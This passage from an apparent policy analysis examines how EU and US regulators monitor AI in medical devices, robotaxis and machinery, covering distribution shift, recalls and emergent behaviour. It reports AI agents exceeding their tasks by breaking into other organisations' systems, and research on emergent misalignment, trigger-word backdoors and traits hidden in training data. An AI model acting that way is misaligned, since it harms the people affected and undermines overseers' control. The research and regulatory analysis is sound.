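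*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article from April 2026, explains that hospitals normally find errors by comparing one reader's report with another's. If a program clears normal X-rays by itself, there is no second report, so the hospital loses this check. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the program has cleared, and warns against relying on incident reports.

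The FDA has been authorising AI devices since the 1990s and is now starting to address the problem. In late 2026 it gave ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, a contract to monitor AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is still looking for hospitals to help it develop a method, and its president gave no timetable.

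### Controlling the updates

Once monitoring has found a shift, someone must change the threshold, retrain the model or narrow its domain. Each of these can cause new errors, and there may be little evidence to guide the change. In the London mammography trial, the team reset the threshold after 3,678 scans. That was enough to show that the program was recalling too many women. But at the trial's overall rate, about 30 of the women scanned would have had cancer, too few to show how many cancers the new threshold would miss.

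A sector body can deal with distribution shift in advance through a change control plan like the FDA's, which could let a company change thresholds quickly, provided it later checks for missed cancers.

### What recalls and incident reports can reveal

Recalls of AI medical devices in the United States are uncommon and often come early. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share among all devices cleared by the same route. After adjusting for other factors, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

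Ren and colleagues, using a slightly different list, counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. Companies or regulators recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But after adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing evidence had a small effect, with a plausible range that included no effect. Problems with how people used the device were more strongly linked to recalls. Ren and colleagues suggest that these problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike those where it was tested, but their data could not confirm this.

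In Lee and colleagues' data, 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, and the rate fell to less than 1% a year by the fourth and fifth. This pattern fits the idea that many devices fail when first used in real conditions. Gradual decline should instead cause recalls to accumulate over the years, so either it is rare or nobody notices it. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it would miss a company quietly retraining a failing model.

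The FDA's incident reports cannot show which explanation is right. Babic and colleagues examined all 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. No report gave the event's location, and nearly a third gave no date, so researchers could not look for a decline at one hospital or over time. The reports also omitted how often people used each device, so nobody could calculate an incident rate.

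Better reporting forms would fix only part of this. American law requires a report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that assigns a patient an 80% chance of having a disease when the patient turns out to be healthy. That is not a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program assigns 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single patient's case shows it. Covariate shift and concept drift are not reportable events under the FDA's system. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report changes in training data and conditions of use every three months.

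Low numbers of reports are therefore hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study from September 2025, found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other devices on the same route to market. AI devices could be safer, since most only analyse images, or doctors could seldom recognise the devices' errors, because a patient with a missed cancer looks the same as a healthy one until someone finds the cancer.

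EU device law is somewhat better placed to detect distribution shift, because manufacturers must report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents as well as individual serious ones. But trend reporting works only if someone recognises each incident.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Other failures are visible to everyone. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 of them because a software fault could send them into closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). Some had already driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

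The problem continued after the recall. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes repeated incidents in construction zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow all the cars on a road. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five operating areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Ten days after the order, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz 2026) reported two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by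 hand.

These look like cases of distribution shift. A closed lane is a rare change to a familiar road, and an officer's hand signals replace the usual traffic lights. Public accounts attribute the failures to software without specifying whether a learned component was at fault, so distribution shift is only a likely explanation.

The two authorities used different powers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, oversees recalls, which require the company to identify and repair a defect. California had issued a permit that it could amend, so it could remove freeways from the operating domain without waiting for Waymo to find the cause, and the cars could continue driving on city streets. The forklift's regulators have no power this precise, because a market surveillance authority can restrict or ban a dangerous truck, but no permit lists the places where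 the truck may work.

California's power depended on people noticing the failures, which was easy because a driverless car among traffic cones is obvious to road workers, police and anyone with a phone. If Waymo's cars had slowly become a little worse at judging cyclists' speed, no single video would have shown it, and the state would have needed the company's own data.

### Would Articles 12 and 72 catch more?

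The AI Act's duties on logging (Article 12) and monitoring (Article 72) apply before anyone is hurt or reports a fault. Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider can compare the results with the accuracy figure that Article 15 requires in the instructions. American device law has no general duty of this kind.

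This improves the detection of changes in inputs and prevalence. If the mole checker's logs recorded each result and the quality of each photograph, the company could see that new phone cameras were producing darker pictures, or that the alarm rate had fallen from 18% to 10.8%, and it would have little excuse for not checking.

The duties are weaker where the company needs to know the true diagnosis. Article 72 lets the provider use data from deployers but does not require clinics to send diagnoses, and privacy law may make them reluctant. Logs may also be deleted too soon. The Act requires providers to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that their program had missed, which a company that deleted its logs after six months could not do. Luis and colleagues had a milder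 version of this problem when their platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted the records from one of the two trusts.

Article 72 also doesn't specify how often the provider must check, how many cases it must examine or how large a decline should concern it. A company could look at one national average a year and argue that it had complied. Kore and colleagues' X-ray experiment shows how much an average can hide. The authority would see the data only if it asked for them or the company decided that it had to report a problem.

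Sector bodies are better placed than a general AI authority to fill these gaps because they know where the true outcomes are recorded. Among family doctors' patients, only about 1 in 900 of those cleared by the mole checker has melanoma, so sampling cleared patients would be an expensive way to look for missed cancers. If dermatologists examined 300 and found none, the rule of three would show only that the rate was below 1%, which is about nine times the expected rate. Starting from the diagnoses is far more efficient. The company could take 100 melanomas from a cancer registry and look up the program's result for each patient. The program should have missed about 10, and 20 misses would be a clear warning.

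Device law already requires companies to keep collecting clinical data after sale, so a notified body could ask for such a check today. The check would work only if the program had logged each result and the company had kept the logs until the diagnosis was known. Device law does not require this, and the AI Act requires it only in part. A sector rule could be stricter than both laws by basing the storage period on how long the disease takes to appear and requiring a report to the authority whenever the detection rate falls below the declared rate.

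## Can sector bodies assess emergent behaviour?

A company can monitor its system for distribution shift because it knows what the system is supposed to do. Emergent behaviour is harder to catch because, by definition, nobody specified or foresaw it. It can come from interaction, as with the forty forklifts that blocked a warehouse's fire exits. Researchers also use the term for abilities that appear as models grow and for unwanted traits that spread from narrow training, and each of these three kinds needs a different test.

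### Abilities that appear with scale

Machine-learning researchers usually call an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones do not. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give arithmetic as an example in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, and acknowledge that some critics find this usage too broad. The safety concern is that tests of a small model do not predict what a larger one can do.

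Sector bodies face this problem when a manufacturer builds a product on a general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT. Suppose the mole checker's company replaces its image classifier with such a model, so that the software can also write the referral letter and answer the doctor's questions. The model's supplier then releases a larger version. The old version gave obvious nonsense about drug doses, but the new one gives plausible answers, and doctors start to rely on them. A notified body that tested both versions only on photographs of moles would not notice the difference.

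### Traits that spread from narrow training

Companies often adapt a general-purpose model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

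The model did not become broadly harmful when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so flawed code alone did not cause the effect. The researchers propose that the model infers a harmful intention from the examples and carries it into other subjects. The 20% figure comes from a small set of selected questions, and reported rates depend heavily on which questions researchers ask, so it does not estimate how often a product would misbehave.

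Medical companies have some reason to worry, because other teams produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on narrow sets of bad advice, including medical advice. A sensible company would not choose such examples, but an archive of old referral letters may contain wrong advice. Researchers who trained a model on incorrect text written by people also found broad misalignment, though it was strongly linked to incoherent answers, which testers would notice more easily.

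Checking the training data may not be enough. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest, which could still become misaligned. An assessor who read the remaining sequences under Article 10 would have found nothing wrong with them, and would have needed to know which model produced them to identify the risk.

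### Effects of interaction

A company can also combine models that behave well separately into a system that behaves badly. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a financial adviser in which one AI agent analyses data, others plan and execute trades, and another evaluates risk. Their interaction may produce behaviour that none of the models shows alone, so someone has to assess the whole system.

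During 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

Sector bodies are probably better at assessing interaction than the other two kinds of emergence. Aviation authorities have long required airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment that coordinates between two aircraft, so that one climbs while the other descends. A machinery regulator could likewise require manufacturers to test several trucks at one crossing. A general AI authority would be less likely to think of that test.

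### Why intended purpose is a weak boundary

Product safety law judges a product against its intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that starting from the intended purpose does not work for language models. They imagine software that helps family doctors look for lung cancer on X-rays of patients aged 40 to 85. If a doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess instead, it will probably answer, and the product then has a use that its manufacturer never assessed. They propose starting with what users might ask and what could go wrong, then working back to a purpose that the manufacturer can defend.

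The duty to consider foreseeable misuse covers part of this problem. A doctor's question about an abscess is easy to foresee, but emergent misalignment was not, since Betley and colleagues knew of nobody who had predicted it. Now that they have published their results, a manufacturer that fine-tunes a large language model would struggle to call the effect unforeseeable.

A manufacturer might instruct the model to stay within its purpose. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this approach with GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was not an authorised medical device, and so could support a clinician's judgment but not direct it. They then asked each model about five medical emergencies, such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, five times each.

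GPT-4 recommended a specific diagnosis or treatment in all 25 answers, and Llama-3 did so in 13. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates. On routine preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the limits. The emergency advice was medically sound, so the experiment does not show that the models would harm patients. It shows that a written instruction is not a reliable boundary, though newer models may follow such instructions better. A company that wants the mole checker to say only "refer" or "no further action" should write ordinary code that blocks every other output.

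Many doctors and patients use chatbots that nobody has approved as medical products. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, a June 2026 paper, cites a figure of 72% for the share of physicians who used AI in practice that year, many through consumer tools. European device law mostly does not apply to these tools. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that the maker's intended purpose generally decides whether a product is a medical device, so a general chatbot does not become one just because people use it that way.

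Chatbots also give fewer medical warnings than they used to. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. Yet *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (February 2026) found that most versions could identify emergencies but were unreliable at advising on less urgent cases.

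A maker's own description can bring a chatbot closer to regulation as a medical device. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health already includes diagnosis from symptoms, so the FDA should regulate it as a device. If sector bodies accepted that argument, they would have to assess products that users can ask almost anything.

### Who supervises the model and who supervises the product

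The EU's AI Act places duties on makers of general-purpose models that are separate from the rules for products containing those models. Article 53 requires most of these makers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces these duties, and changes to product law would not alter that.

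National authorities usually supervise the product. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office has exclusive power over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but not over AI related to products listed in Annex I. If Google built a medical device on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the device. EU legislators explained in recital 31 that national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervision.

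Article 25 is meant to get information from the supplier to the product maker. The current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page requires anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not.

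A separate rule applies when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example when a hospital adapts a chatbot to diagnose patients. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use, which a chatbot maker can do with one sentence in its terms of use.

The 2026 amendments also allow fines for breaching either duty, but only once the duties apply, which for AI in products is from 2 August 2028. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that officials in Parliament had provisionally agreed on penalties and on extending the duties to makers of general-purpose models.

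The result differs between a lift and a forklift that use the same model:

| | Lift (Section A) | Forklift (Section B) |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker's duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Apply | Apply |
| Written agreement with suppliers, Article 25(4) | Required, unless the Commission limits it under Article 2(13) | Not required |
| Product authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model, Article 75(3) | Yes | No, on a literal reading of Article 2(2) |

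The Commission could limit Article 25 for medical devices only if device law protected patients equally well. Device law makes manufacturers control their suppliers but does not require suppliers to cooperate, so it would be a weak substitute.

### Could a sector body get the access it needs?

Weissman and colleagues needed only to ask the model questions, which any notified body can do once it has the finished product. Testing for emergent misalignment takes more, because an assessor has to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), existing tests measure a model's safety at a single point in time, so they cannot separate what fine-tuning changed from what was already there. The paper's benchmark compares the two versions on eight kinds of bad behaviour and includes a matched model fine-tuned on harmless data. A notified body could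 run this comparison if the manufacturer arranged access to the original model.

Even this comparison can miss a problem. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular word, so an assessor who never used that word would not see the misbehaviour.

The most promising methods require access to the model's internals, the numbers it computes as it runs. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a pattern linked to broad misalignment exists in these numbers before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's scores on alignment questions after fine-tuning from its internal state beforehand.

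A notified body that assesses a Section A product can examine a trained model's parameters as a last resort. But it exercises this power against the manufacturer, which may not have the parameters. Many companies use a general-purpose model through a cloud service and never hold a copy. Schnurr points out that they may have a contract with the cloud company but none with the model's maker. The problem is worse for agents that consult websites while they run, because a website's owner may not know that it is supplying a high-risk system.

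Article 25(4) also leaves open how much a supplier must share. Schnurr fears that suppliers may refuse to serve makers of high-risk products if the duty looks uncertain or excessive, and recommends flexible guidance with worked examples. CERRE's work on the subject received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties. Still, a device maker cannot offer patients the best models if it loses access to them. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help small manufacturers most because they have little power to negotiate with large model makers.

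The AI Office has stronger powers, since Article 92 lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself and demand access to it, but the help it gives product authorities is narrower. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), a market surveillance authority can ask for assistance when it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The AI Office then passes on the information it considers relevant, but this does not help a notified body assess a product before sale.

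The AI Office may also know less than product authorities assume. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the strictest duties on model makers rest on the companies' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The 2026 regulation says the AI Office should have enough expert staff but sets no number.

### How much room does a narrow component leave?

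For many products, a sector body may not need any of this. The forklift's camera only reports whether a person is in the truck's path, so it cannot give medical advice or break into a computer, and its developers froze it before sale. Its failures are missed people and false alarms, which machinery engineers can measure. Emergent misalignment also seems to need a capable model. Betley and colleagues saw almost none in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, although other researchers have found some in much smaller models.

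This is a good argument for letting sector bodies assess narrow components, as long as the limit on outputs is real. EASA's approach fits this argument well, since a component with a declared operating domain and a fixed set of outputs leaves fewer surprises to look for. But limited outputs can still be wrong. A mole checker that can only output "refer" or "no further action" could wrongly clear patients after bad fine-tuning. Ordinary accuracy tests should catch that unless the errors appear only under unusual conditions. Narrow outputs also do not prevent interaction effects, as the forklifts that blocked the fire exits were narrow and frozen too.

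The case for a general layer is much stronger when a product contains a general-purpose model, and emergent behaviour is probably the best reason to keep one. The same model may sit inside a medical device, a toy and a lift's emergency intercom. If each sector's assessors had to evaluate it, they would repeat one another's work, which is the kind of duplication that supporters of displacement want to end, and few would have the skills or access to do it. The AI Office can evaluate the model once for all of them.

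Supporters of displacement can point out that the AI Office will assess the original model for emergent behaviour anyway, because model makers' duties do not depend on whether a product is in Section A or Section B. But the product maker fine-tunes the model, connects it to other software and puts it in front of users after that assessment. Betley and colleagues' results suggest that a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour far outside the task it was trained on. Whoever assesses the product has to check for such changes, and needs the model supplier's cooperation to do so.

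For machinery, the move to Section B removed the rule that secures this cooperation. The Commission cannot restore it through its delegated acts, because they bind machine manufacturers and not the companies that supply AI models. A forklift manufacturer that wanted to use a general-purpose model to let drivers give the truck spoken instructions would have to negotiate for access on its own. Legislators could close the gap by adding the supplier's duty in Article 25(4) and the authority's right to ask the AI Office for information to the provisions that still apply to Section B products.
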